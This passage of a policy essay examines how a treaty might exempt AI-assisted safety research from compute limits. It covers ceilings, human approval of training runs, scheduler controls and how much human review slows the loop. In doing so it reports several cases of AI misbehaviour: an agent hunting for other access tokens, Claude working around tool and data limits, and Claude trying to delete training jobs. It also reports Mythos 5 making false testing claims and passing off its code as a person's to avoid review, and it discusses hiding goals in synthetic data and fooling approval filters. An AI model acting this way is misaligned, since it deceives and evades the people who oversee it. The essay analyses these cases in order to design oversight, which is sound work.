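The obvious remedy is to lower the ceiling. The draft allows the head of the technical body to do so immediately for 30 days, after which the coalition's Executive Council must agree. But lowering the ceiling would gradually restrict safety research. Fine-tuning a 70-billion-parameter model organism on 100 million tokens takes 4.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The ceiling would drop below that after five years if it fell threefold every year, or in the third year if it fell tenfold every year. Researchers could switch to smaller models, which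 would have improved by then, but they could no longer freely study faults that depend on model size.

Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window* that the hardware limit also erodes. As dangerous models take less computing power to train, governments have to monitor ever smaller clusters. If a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train one, control through computing power would probably become infeasible.

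### Ideas found on small models

Labs usually try a new idea on small models and scale it up if it works. A limit on the computing power used in exempt research would therefore fail to separate safety work from capabilities work if most useful ideas can be found below it.

The evidence suggests that many capabilities advances can be developed within such a limit. Barnett catalogued 36 innovations in pretraining, the initial and largest stage of training, that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 used, and estimated the computation behind the paper that introduced each one. The experiments for the Transformer, the network design behind almost all current language models, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips, or 1/250 of the draft's lower threshold. A quarter of the innovations took a negligible amount, mainly because they were faster ways to do the same arithmetic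 and could be checked without training a whole model. About half would have been possible with no more computation than it took to train GPT-2, a language model from 2019, or with only eight H100 chips.

A limit on chips can block some capabilities work that a limit on FLOP would allow. One innovation, ZeRO, divides a model's training data and bookkeeping among many chips. Testing it required hardware equal to about 50 H100s but used hardly any FLOP in total.

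The catalogue covers published successes, so it leaves out failed attempts, the leading companies' private methods, and much of the later work that confirmed each idea at scale. Among innovations that needed more than a negligible amount of computation, the median amount was growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that trend continued, the median would reach about 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028, and a ceiling of 10²² FLOP would then block far more innovations than it would have in the past. But researchers short of computing power would presumably learn to use less.

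The best argument that a ceiling would slow progress comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). It measures an improvement by a factor *f*, meaning that if the old method needs *C* FLOP to reach some level of performance, the new one needs *C* ÷ *f*. Earlier estimates assumed that *f* is the same at every scale. To test this, Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers and LSTMs, the design that Transformers replaced, with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM at one level of performance and 29 times less at a more demanding level.

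They then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for notable models in 2023:

| Change | Estimated saving at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|
| From LSTMs to early Transformers | 352-fold |
| A better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7-fold |
| All other changes they counted | 2.6-fold |
| Together | About 3,360-fold |

The first two changes save more as models grow, and they account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain from all changes since 2012 might be only 20-fold. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on computing power could make it harder to discover improvements as well as to benefit from them, since the most important ones may look modest, or in some cases even harmful, in small experiments.

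This argument supports a much lower ceiling than the draft's. The paper estimates a 352-fold saving at almost exactly 10²² FLOP, so a lab in the free tier could see nearly all of it. The paper's experiments revealed the Transformer's advantage with runs of less than 10¹⁸ FLOP. A lab that compares two methods at several small sizes can notice that one method's advantage is growing, even if the gap is still small.

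Their results also suggest that a ceiling on computing power might hold for years and then fail suddenly. For a fixed budget of about 10²² operations, progress since 2012 averaged 2.1-fold a year, but most of it came from one invention in 2017. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which uses an earlier version of the same research, estimates that the part of the gain that does not depend on scale is only about 9% a year.

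The extrapolation is a weak point because the LSTM runs stayed below 10¹⁷ FLOP, and Epoch AI objects to drawing conclusions about models some five or six orders of magnitude larger. The trend may also reflect researchers' goals. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that they found methods suited to large runs because they were scaling up, and that under a lasting limit they might develop methods that make ever better use of small ones. Some already do this in the NanoGPT speedrun, which Gundlach describes in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*. It is a contest to train a model of about 124 million parameters to a set standard as fast as possible on eight H100s. Even a full hour on those chips comes to less than 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

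Data may matter more than any of these methods. Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* used experiments with small models to compare changes to models and to training data between 2019 and 2025, and found that the data made the larger difference. It warns against concluding too simply that the work on models was unimportant. Epoch AI also suspects that better data explains much of the progress, because models improved in 2025 without much growth in training computation. An exemption that limits only training would not restrict work on data, because an AI assistant can filter, rewrite and generate training data using inference alone.

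How much this matters depends on who else the ceiling applies to. Under the draft, nobody may train a large model, so a discovery made on small models can't be used on large ones until the halt ends. If the ceiling applies only to AI-run research, the lab's staff can use the discovery at full scale immediately.

### Safety experiments that a ceiling would stop

A limit on FLOP affects safety research mainly when researchers have to train a model from scratch. A common rule of thumb is that a lab gets the best results from a given amount of computation by training on about 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a run of 10²² FLOP produces a model with about 9 billion parameters, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP produces one with about 90 billion.

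To test whether removing descriptions of deceptive AI from the training data makes a model more honest, researchers would have to train two models from scratch, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. The draft would allow both runs if each model had 9 billion parameters, but it bans the runs needed to learn whether the result holds for a frontier model. The same applies to research on realistic model organisms whose flaw arises during the original training.

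The limits leave much more room for fine-tuning. With 10²² FLOP, a lab could train a 70-billion-parameter model on 24 billion tokens, and the separate limit of 10²³ FLOP allows ten times as many. Either is ample for planting a flaw or testing a modest fix, but might not be enough to repeat the long reinforcement learning that companies give their best models, and new faults could appear during that training.

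Some safety methods may also prove useful only in large models. Epoch AI argues that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way to make models helpful and well behaved, would plausibly have been wasted on a model the size of GPT-2 but became very important for GPT-4. This is an informed opinion rather than an experimental result, but it fits the experience of Wen and colleagues. Their small-scale method failed to carry over to Claude Sonnet 4, a failure they might have missed under a strict limit on computing power.

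The draft's list of approved techniques could be a greater obstacle than the ceiling. Above 10²² FLOP, a lab may use only methods on the list, and a new alignment method won't be on it yet. Researchers could develop the method on small models, but before testing it on a medium-sized one, they would need the technical body to add it to the list or grant an exemption. A research exemption could give such runs a presumption of approval. The technical body would still have to judge their purpose, but only for a few larger experiments rather than thousands of small ones.

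### Limits on model size

A ceiling could instead limit the number of parameters. This would be even easier to check, since anyone with the weight file can count them, but it would allow some large training runs and block small experiments. A lab could train a 1-billion-parameter model on 100 trillion tokens, using 6 × 10²³ FLOP, while a researcher could not fine-tune a large open model on even a few examples. Researchers would then be unable to study emergent misalignment, which Schreiber and Goldstein found consistently only in open models with more than 200 billion parameters.

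Limits on model size also become less effective over time, as smaller models become more capable. In Epoch AI's comparison, gpt-oss-20b, which has about 20 billion parameters, did substantially better on a test of general knowledge than GPT-3, which has 175 billion, though both used about the same amount of training computation. For models that use only some of their parameters for each token, the law would also have to state whether to count all the parameters or only those in use.

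The draft contains something close to a limit on model size, though for a different purpose. No unmonitored cluster may have more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory on its AI chips. Ordinary training needs roughly 16 bytes per parameter for the weights, the corrections to them and other running records, so such a cluster could fully train a model of at most about 80 billion parameters. Running a model needs only one or two bytes per parameter, and fine-tuning it with a LoRA adds little to that, so the cluster could run or lightly fine-tune much larger models.

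The memory limit is meant to prevent distributed training, in which many small clusters, each legal on its own, train one large model over ordinary network connections. Barnett considers a memory limit a possible first response and a lower limit on cluster size a possible second, though the latter would require more intrusive tracking of chips. For safety research, a memory limit is better than a parameter limit because it restricts full training far more than inference.

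### Reserving shares of a company's computing power

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind the rival to MIRI's plan, proposed dividing up computing power instead of capping runs. *How to pace the US frontier* suggested that the US government require frontier companies to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research that they publish. Companies could donate the safety share to nonprofits instead. At most 5% would remain for capabilities work. Auditors with extensive access inside the companies would check the shares.

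This would permit the large safety experiments that a ceiling prevents. A company with 100,000 H100s, running at 40% of their theoretical rate, could put about 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP a month into safety research. But the remaining 5% would still provide 5 × 10²⁴ a month, five times the largest run that the MIRI draft allows, and both amounts would grow as the company bought more chips. Shares slow capabilities work relative to what the company could otherwise do, but they set no absolute limit on it.

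The AI Futures Project expects regulators to find it very hard to distinguish safety from capabilities research, because companies know more than regulators and most projects will probably mix the two. It therefore proposes that companies be required, by default, to publish the results and code of everything they run on the safety share. If a company used that share for capabilities work, its competitors would benefit from research that it alone had funded.

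If companies must publish their safety experiments, they may keep their best code and newest methods out of those experiments to avoid revealing them, which would make the research less relevant to the models they build. The proposal would therefore let companies withhold some details, such as a model's architecture, and let researchers ask auditors for permission to withhold more. The auditors would have to make sure that any capabilities progress was still published.

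Even honest safety research would help capabilities somewhat. In its forecasts, the project assumes that the 25% safety share would advance capabilities as much as another 5% used on them directly, which would double the effective capabilities budget. The project therefore recommends starting with a safety share of about 5%, which would be tolerable even if companies used all of it on capabilities, and raising it only if the results look good. Auditors could also estimate how much a company would gain by using its safety findings in its own frontier models, and adjust the share to match.

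The share for customers has loopholes too. A company could have an outside firm use its models to generate training data and send it back, or it could train on its customers' conversations. The project would forbid both. Its simplest option is a temporary pause in which all computing power goes to customers. Companies might generate and store data before the pause to use when it ends. People could also keep making inference more efficient.

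The project considers a fixed share worse than a well-run system of risk assessments, because most of the extra time it gains comes while models are still relatively weak. The project would prefer to have that time later, when mistakes are more dangerous and AI assistants are better at safety research.

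## What would human approval of training runs and weight changes have to involve?

An approval rule requires someone to look at each training run before it starts, unlike a ceiling on computation or a reserved share of it. But a lab could technically comply by having somebody press a button for every run, so the rule's value depends on what that person must know and do before approving it.

### The Beijing red line

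Scientists were calling for human approval by March 2024, when the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between leading AI researchers, was held in Beijing. The Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao attended, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes five limits on AI. One would bar AI systems from copying or improving themselves, or building other systems of similar or greater ability, "without explicit human approval and assistance".

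Because the statement also requires "assistance", an AI system that did all the work and then obtained a human signature would still cross the line. But the line covers only new systems at least as capable as the one that builds them. The Claude agents in Anthropic's August study mostly trained models far weaker than themselves, which the statement would permit without approval. The line would apply to the last experiment, in which Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for a slightly more capable model.

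The statement does not define what counts as approval. A year later, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* that the criteria for meaningful approval remained unclear. Their paper, which came out of a two-day workshop with 20 participants, recommends four safeguards.

Clymer and colleagues recommend four safeguards, two of which should be in place by the time AI agents do most of a lab's research and engineering. They define that point as the one where giving up the agents would reduce the lab's productivity more than laying off half its engineers and researchers. By then, developers should thoroughly understand how their systems are trained, tested and shown to be safe, and should have tools to detect agents seriously misusing computing power, for example by starting unauthorised training runs. The other two should be in place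 before agents can rapidly produce catastrophic capabilities with little human help. Developers should promptly tell their governments about any catastrophic risks that emerge, and protect their software from theft by outsiders, employees and AI systems.

None of these safeguards defines approval, but the duty to understand suggests a standard for it. Clymer and colleagues want developers to understand the facts about their models' development, not just know them. They also want developers not to rely on AI systems to assess safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust those systems. An approver who met this standard could explain what a run is for and what might go wrong.

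### What goes into an approval

The approver needs enough skill to understand the run and enough independence to refuse it. The researcher in charge of a project usually has the skill, but she is less independent because she wants the result.

The person approving a run also needs to see the right material. Under the MIRI treaty draft by Scher and colleagues, a lab planning a run above 10²² FLOP must show all its training code and data to the coalition's technical body, which can refuse the run if it doesn't get enough access. The body may ask for further documents, but the draft does not list the run's purpose among the things a lab must report. That suits a treaty that mainly limits scale and technique. An exemption for safety research would probably need to require labs to state the purpose of a run, at least for larger runs.

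The data is the hardest part to review. A training set of 100 million tokens, enough to plant a flaw in a 70-billion-parameter model, contains roughly 75 million words. One person reading 250 words a minute would need 5,000 hours to finish it. In practice, the approver would read a sample and the program that generated the rest. Clymer and colleagues warn that a misaligned agent could hide goals in synthetic data, and Cloud and colleagues' experiment with number sequences shows that even a full reading might miss them. The approver therefore also needs to know which model wrote the data.

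An assistant's argument for a training run may make the approver's decision worse. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automated check that can replace a human approver in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. The check receives the user's requests and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, because a persuasive explanation could lead it to a bad decision. It performed worse when the engineers also gave it those explanations and the output of the agent's tools. Human approvers can be persuaded too, so it would be sensible for them to examine the code, data and settings before reading the assistant's argument.

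A lab can seek approval for a single run, for a class of runs, or for the release of the finished model. Approving single runs gives people the most control and the most work. Approving only the release leaves every experiment unreviewed, including those from which the lab learns how to build a better model. A class approval covers any run within stated limits, so the limits must be precise. Anthropic tested its check on Claude's actions against 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than the user wanted, and the check missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that the engineers examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said earlier as permission for the action. A class approval for "experiments on sycophancy" would invite the same mistake. An approval that names the base model, the data sources, the largest permitted run and an expiry date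 would leave less to interpret.

Long runs also need adjusting during training. Engineers may reduce the size of each change to the weights, or skip a batch of data that causes trouble. Under the treaty draft, the technical body approves a set of small modifications in advance, and the lab reports each one when making it. The body can ask for checkpoints, which are saved copies of the model, and can pause a run or a whole class of runs if the model shows worrying capabilities or behaviour. Without some power of this kind, approval would depend entirely on what people could predict before the run started.

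The treaty draft places its duties on states, which would have to decide in their own laws which individuals are legally responsible. Stan reported that Representative Khanna's bill would leave approval of self-improving models to a federal agency, punish people who knowingly deploy an unauthorised system, and require AI companies to carry extensive liability insurance before releasing models. Neither measure clearly covers a reviewer who approves a harmful run without reading the code. Making the reviewer alone liable would encourage her to refuse everything, while making only the company liable would give her little personal reason to look closely. A law could instead hold the person who submits a run responsible for describing it accurately, the reviewer for doing the review, and the company for giving her enough time.

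### From a click to an inspector's signature

| Form of approval | Who decides | Likely delay | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click in the lab's own tool | The researcher running the project | Seconds | She wants the result |
| Two-person rule | The researcher and a colleague | Minutes to hours | Both work for the same company and may trust each other too readily |
| Outside board | Independent experts | Days or weeks | It can handle few runs and depends on what the lab shows it |
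| Written consent on site | A US and a Chinese inspector, either of whom can refuse | Depends on staffing | A rival state may refuse for reasons unrelated to safety |

Requiring two people to approve each training run takes little effort and makes it harder for one careless or dishonest employee to start a dangerous run. It offers much less protection when the whole company wants the run to go ahead. An outside board is better placed to refuse, but it would be too slow to review an experiment that lasts half an hour.

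The inspectors in the MIRI draft are the most independent of the four, since each represents a government that would suffer if the other government cheated. To protect the lab's secrets, they may not remove data or storage devices. The draft uses this procedure only for medium-sized runs. An exemption for AI-assisted research could also match the type of approval to the size of the run, with a two-person rule for small runs and an outside board for the few large ones.

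### Keeping an AI system from starting a training job

A ban on AI-run training jobs needs controls inside the lab's computer systems. Labs usually share their chips through a scheduler, a program that queues jobs and assigns them to free machines. An agent using a researcher's account can submit a job to the scheduler just as the researcher can.

The lab would give the agent separate credentials. Its account could read code and results and propose jobs, but not launch them. The researchers' accounts should require something an agent can't copy, such as a physical security key. Anthropic's engineers describe a case in which an agent failed to log in to a service and, without asking, began searching the system for other access tokens.

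Each proposed job would wait in a queue, and only a human reviewer could release it. When a reviewer releases a job, the system would record a hash of its code, settings and data, and the scheduler would not run the job if any of them changed afterwards. Otherwise an agent could get approval for one script and replace it with another.

The lab also has to limit what the agent may edit. The agent needs its own workspace for writing code, but it should not be able to change released code, files that a running job will read, the scheduler's settings or its own permissions. Write access to a data folder would be enough to let it alter a run that a person had properly approved.

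These controls fail if the agent has direct access to chips, because a chip that runs a model can also train one. The lab could instead run inference for the agent and return text, activations or the results of steering, without letting the agent run its own code on the machine. This would hinder some interpretability research that needs unusual operations. Small probes can be trained on ordinary processors, which is another reason to exempt training below a minimum size. To detect larger training runs that evade these controls, the lab would need the monitoring tools that Clymer and colleagues recommend. Logs of every job would also help outsiders check for such runs.

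An instruction not to train models would be a poor substitute for these barriers, because agents have worked around restrictions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude got past limits on its tools or on access to data. The cases involved websites and servers, not training runs, and Anthropic found they had minimal real-world impact. Rijo (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the report gives neither the number of incidents nor the share of runs affected, so how often this happens is unknown.

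### Scripts, restarts and other edge cases

Even with these controls, the law has to define what it means for an AI system to run a job. The table shows a plausible reading of the two rules.

| What the AI system does | Human approval of weight changes | No AI-run training jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Writes a script that a person reads and starts | Allowed | Allowed if the person decides on the design |
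| Writes a script that trains 500 models from a fixed list of settings | Allowed if the approval covers the list | Allowed if a person decides on the list |
| Chooses each new run after seeing the last score | Allowed if the approval covers the whole search | Forbidden |
| Restarts a crashed run without changes | Covered by the original approval | Allowed if the law treats it as the same job |
| Restarts a crashed run with new settings | Needs approval, unless someone approved the change in advance | Forbidden |
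| Stops a run | Allowed | Forbidden on a literal reading |
| Scores a model's answers during reinforcement learning | Allowed if the approval covers the scoring model | Unclear |

When a person starts a script that an AI wrote, her understanding of the script matters more than the act of starting it. If she launches whatever the assistant sends her, the AI is in effect running the job. Anthropic's automated check evaluates what a script would do when it runs, however the agent has packaged it, and this is a useful principle for human review. A reviewer who did the same for a script that launches 500 runs would review all 500. She can at least see all the settings in advance if the runs are a fixed list, but if the script chooses later runs based on earlier results, she can only approve the method of choosing.

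Ordinary search software has chosen training settings this way for years, and few people would call it an AI system. The treaty draft's definition of AI might still include such software, because it covers systems that learn from experience and improve their performance. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the definition may be too broad. A ban could exempt conventional programs that search within a range set by a person, but an agent might then use an exempt program as a tool.

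Restarts are common because a single faulty chip can halt a large run. Resuming from the last checkpoint with the same code and data involves no new decision about the model, and many schedulers do it automatically, so requiring a researcher's approval each time would make little sense. But if the agent skips the data that seemed to cause the crash, it changes what the model learns. A lab could allow this by adding skips up to a certain amount of data to the draft's list of changes approved in advance, and requiring a report each time.

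Stopping a run should be treated differently from starting one, because an AI monitor that notices something dangerous should be able to halt training at once, even though the choice of when to stop affects the final model. The law could let an AI system stop a run but require a person to resume it. Even this permission needs limits. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the company's automated check once blocked Claude from killing processes and deleting jobs, which would have destroyed training work on hundreds of chips.

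AI grading is perhaps the hardest case. Labs often use one model to grade another's answers during reinforcement learning, and each grade influences the next change to the weights. Nobody could approve the grades one by one. A workable rule might treat the grader as part of the training run, provided that the grader's weights and instructions stay fixed once a person releases the run.

### A minute for each run

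Approval of every run quickly becomes impractical when agents do the experiments. In the August study, a team of five agents made about 150 attempts in 48 hours, or 75 a day. A lab with six such teams would have 450 runs a day to approve. One reviewer working eight hours has

480 minutes ÷ 450 runs ≈ 1.07 minutes per run

If reviewing each run took 15 minutes, the lab would need 14 reviewers. At $150 an hour, the rate the study paid its human researchers, they would cost about $17,000 a day, roughly six times as much as the model time for the 30 agents.

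A reviewer who has only a minute for each training run will probably start approving runs by habit. Hospitals have long had this problem with prescribing software. Studies have found that doctors override from about half to more than 90% of its drug-safety alerts. Many of those overrides are correct, because the software often warns about risks that don't matter for the patient. But constant irrelevant warnings make it easier to dismiss an important one.

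Coding agents provide closer evidence. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, though its engineering post gives 93%. Most of these requests are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. To measure attention directly, Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one ordinary request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

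Two reviewers would still miss most dangerous commands. If each independently catches 13.6%, together they catch 1 − 0.864² ≈ 25%, and this would fall to about 10% after 50 requests. Human review also added little to the automated check. Testers refused only six commands that the check had let through, so the two together would have stopped 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the check alone.

The experiment may understate how careful people can be. The testers were not working on their own projects and had no responsibility for the consequences. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to show that users could do without the prompts. A trained reviewer who is liable for a training run would still get tired, but she should do better than a tester clicking through commands. There is no published figure for how much better she would do.

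### Reviewing fewer runs properly

Supporters of approval rules can reply that these results count against frequent, trivial requests, not against human review in general. Anthropic's figures partly support this. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents but 3% of individual permission requests. Some users probably reject a plan because they wanted something else, not because it is unsafe, but they do seem to be reading it. A reviewer could similarly spend an hour on the plan for a whole class of runs and let the agents carry it out within fixed limits.

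She could then use the time saved to examine some runs in detail. If she picks them at random, her chance of finding at least one example of a recurring fault is

1 − (1 − pc)ⁿ

where *p* is the share of runs with the fault, *c* is the chance that a careful review notices it, and *n* is the number of runs she reads. In the August study, a monitor found cheating in 2.4% of attempts. Suppose the reviewer reads 38 runs a day, with more than 12 minutes for each, and notices 80% of the cheating she comes across. She has about a 50% chance of finding some on the first day and about a 97% chance within five working days.

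Random sampling is much worse at catching a single dangerous run. If one of the day's 450 runs is dangerous, she has about a 7% chance of reading it and noticing the problem, barely better than the 5% that tired testers managed by clicking through everything.

To catch rare dangers, the lab has to choose which runs she reads. Anthropic's check has a fast first stage that errs on the side of blocking. It flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the cases in which Claude had overstepped. At those rates, she would get about 38 harmless runs a day out of 450, along with nearly all the dangerous ones. If she still noticed the problem in 80% of the dangerous runs she read, she would catch about three-quarters of all dangerous runs in the same eight hours. Anthropic measured the rates on coding actions, so they are only a rough guide to training runs, where the danger may be in the data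 instead of the command.

Some engineers already decide what to review based on risk. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who had built a prototype that sent only sensitive actions to a person. He now uses an automated check for all his coding but still reviews work that affects other teams himself. Anthropic also recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

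The filter would be an AI system, which matters if the reason for human approval is distrust of AI. Apollo Research, a safety organisation, attacked Anthropic's check with synthetic examples, and 7% of them still got through after improvements. An agent that understood the filter could try to make a dangerous run look routine. The lab could build the filter on an unrelated model and also keep the random sample, which might reveal faults the filter was never designed to find.

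Class approvals can also expand to cover almost everything. By June 2026, nearly half of active command-line users of Claude Code had written rules that let certain commands run without asking for approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. Anthropic's automated mode ignores the broadest rules. A regulator could similarly refuse to recognise any class approval that doesn't limit the model, the data and the amount of computation.

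An approval rule with such limits could let the August agents test and revise their methods overnight, which a ban on AI-run training jobs would not allow. A legislature that wants to keep this kind of research would have to accept that people approve the limits and examine only some of the work done within them.

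## If people apply what the AI found, has it improved its successor anyway?

Suppose an approval rule works as intended. Within limits a reviewer approved, a frozen assistant works overnight testing ways to stop small models from cheating on coding tasks, and one method works well. A researcher reads its report and passes it to the team that trains the company's main models, and that team uses the method in its next large training run. The new model cheats less and also completes more of the programs that customers ask for.

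If people approved the experiments and ran the final training, nobody has broken the procedural rules, but the successor model is still better because of an AI's work. Whether a ban should cover this depends on how often safety findings also make models more capable, and on how much the human steps slow the process.

### Safety findings that made models more useful

Learning from human feedback is the standard historical case. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of them working on AI safety, showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated agent and asked which behaviour was better. A second network learned to predict those choices, and its predictions became the reward for training the agent. The researchers wanted a way to give AI systems goals that nobody could write down as a formula.

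OpenAI later applied the method to language models. In its 2022 InstructGPT paper, human raters preferred answers from a model with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Applying the method to the largest version took less than 2% of the computation used to train GPT-3. OpenAI used the same approach in ChatGPT later that year. Safety research had led to far more useful models, and the extra training used so little computation that most limits on computing power would have allowed it.

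Safety and usefulness overlap partly because customers dislike some of the faults that worry safety researchers. The forum post *Confused why a “capabilities research is good for alignment progress” position* notes that InstructGPT sometimes answered like a student bluffing through an exam. A company that only wanted accurate answers would have reason to find and stop this kind of deception, whatever it thought about long-term risk.

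In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, published on 9 June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing the company's researchers, especially the senior ones, and documented five failures to explain why. In one, the model reported that a production release was healthy without checking properly. In others, it claimed to have tested its work end to end when it had not, said it had found a security flaw based on a test it never ran, and tried to pass off its code as a person's to avoid a second review.

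These are mostly failures of honesty and care, and Anthropic tests for similar ones in the card's alignment chapter. A safety team that trained them out would remove some of the reasons the model can't do a researcher's job.

Interpretability has also produced measured gains. Venhoff and colleagues, for example, used steering to bring base models' maths scores closer to those of reasoning models. The agents in Anthropic's April experiment were working on a safety problem when they found better ways to train a strong model on a weak teacher's labels. A developer short of good labels might also want to use those methods.

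### Findings that mainly help oversight

Other results would do little for a successor's abilities. AuditBench showed that the way researchers plant a flaw changes how easily auditors find it. Auditors can use this to judge how far to trust a tool, but it doesn't show a developer how to build a stronger model. Similarly, the steering experiment on Llama 3.3 Nemotron suggested that the model's self-preservation score was probably sound, which matters to anyone who relies on the score.

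Monitoring is another example. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology site, Anthropic has one system that checks its agents' actions before they happen and another that reviews them afterwards. In August 2026 the first examined more than a billion decisions and blocked about 0.002% of them. The second flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50 of those. A discovery that helped choose the right 50 would improve oversight without making any model cleverer.

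The AI's safety work might still speed up AI research indirectly, because a lab with better monitors can safely give its agents more to do. Some audit methods, such as the fine-tuning that restored the sandbagging models' performance, can also be used to get better performance from a model.

A rough dividing line is whether a finding explains how to examine a model or how to change one. The first kind is safer to share freely. But examining a model doesn't fix its faults, so an exemption limited to such findings would defeat much of its purpose.

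### How much do human hands slow the loop?

Suppose people must do a fraction *h* of the work at the old speed, and AI does the rest *s* times faster. If the whole job used to take one unit of time, it now takes h + (1 − h)/s, so

total speed-up = 1 ÷ (h + (1 − h)/s)

However fast the AI becomes, the second term can only shrink towards zero, so the total speed-up can't exceed 1/h. Engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. For example, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review became the constraint at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the company's code.

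On the indirect route, people read the report, decide whether to use the method, fit it into the production system and launch the run. Suppose a project used to take 100 working days, 80 to find and test a method and 20 for these later steps. If AI does the first part 20 times faster, the project takes 24 days, a speed-up of 4.2. However fast the AI gets, the speed-up can't exceed 5. Requiring people only for the later steps is therefore a weak limit on the speed-up. Anything else that AI can't speed up also counts towards *h*, such as the weeks a large training run takes.

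#### Two recent measurements

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed ways for the public to track research inside AI companies. One measures how much of the work AI does. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, had Claude investigate how staff carried out each kind of task, and had a separate Claude model rate the degree of automation. IT之家 reported that in August Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means doing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

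If people did the other 74% at the old speed, the speed-up could not exceed 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35. But Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, so people were probably doing much of the 74% faster too. If only the remaining tenth ran at the old speed, the limit would be about 10, so the 26% figure is compatible with almost any pace. The ratings come from Claude itself, and they measure shares of tasks, whereas *h* is a share of the time the work used to take.

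The human share of the work can also differ greatly between kinds of task. Suppose agents could do 75% of the monitoring work in a lab but only 20% of the programming, and staff did the rest at the old speed. Monitoring could then speed up by a factor of at most 4 and programming by at most 1.25, so a company-wide average would be a poor guide to any particular project.

METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Lorica's (2026) summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. The speed estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when METR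 included models from other labs.

This is a large change from June, when Anthropic wrote in its system card that it saw no sustained doubling of its progress due to AI. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says it is plausible that the models Anthropic had by mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

#### From faster researchers to better models

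Doubling the pace at which models improve takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers, because progress also depends on computing power. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much more. Models improve through larger training runs and better methods. If training runs don't grow any faster, better methods must come perhaps two to three times faster to double the overall pace. Finding them takes both labour and computing power for experiments, so labour must speed up by roughly the square of that, or four to nine times. Each new idea also takes more work than the last, because the easy ones are found first. Cotra's final guess is that AI is now speeding up Anthropic's researchers about tenfold, close to their informal estimate of twelvefold.

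The bottleneck formula limits how much of the research people can still do at the old speed. For a tenfold speed-up, that share can be at most a tenth of the original work. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that doubling overall progress takes a labour speed-up of only about 5, which would allow up to a fifth. Both guesses leave little of the research at its former pace.

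Greenblatt has also proposed a simple model, in which progress in methods is proportional to

labour^0.55 × computing power for experiments^0.45

Combining it with the bottleneck formula shows what a required human share would achieve, if computing power for experiments kept to its old path.

| Share of the work that people do at the old speed | Largest speed-up of research labour | Largest speed-up in finding better methods |
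|---|---|---|
| 74% | 1.35 | 1.2 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.5 |
| 20% | 5 | 2.4 |
| 10% | 10 | 3.5 |
| 1% | 100 | 13 |

The last column understates the risk if the company buys more chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a lab whose researchers become faster has a strong incentive to expand its experiments in proportion. Research would then speed up as much as labour does, because the two exponents in Greenblatt's model add up to 1, and the limit at a 50% human share would rise from 1.5 to 2. Tadepalli calculates that this expansion brings AI's part in Anthropic's acceleration below half, and he favours rules that restrict computing power for research. This implies that a human bottleneck in an exemption works better alongside a cap on experiments.

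These figures describe labs where new models keep replacing old ones as research assistants, and a freeze would break that cycle. If ideas get harder to find, as Cotra assumes, AI's help has to keep growing to sustain a faster pace. A frozen assistant can't provide that growth except through more copies or a better scaffold, so its contribution to successor models would gradually fade. If the lab is allowed to use each successor as the next assistant, the gains compound. Cotra warns that simple extrapolation then leads to superintelligence within a year, and METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over that time. By this reasoning, the date at which the assistant is frozen limits the feedback loop more than human sign-off does.

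### Restricting topics

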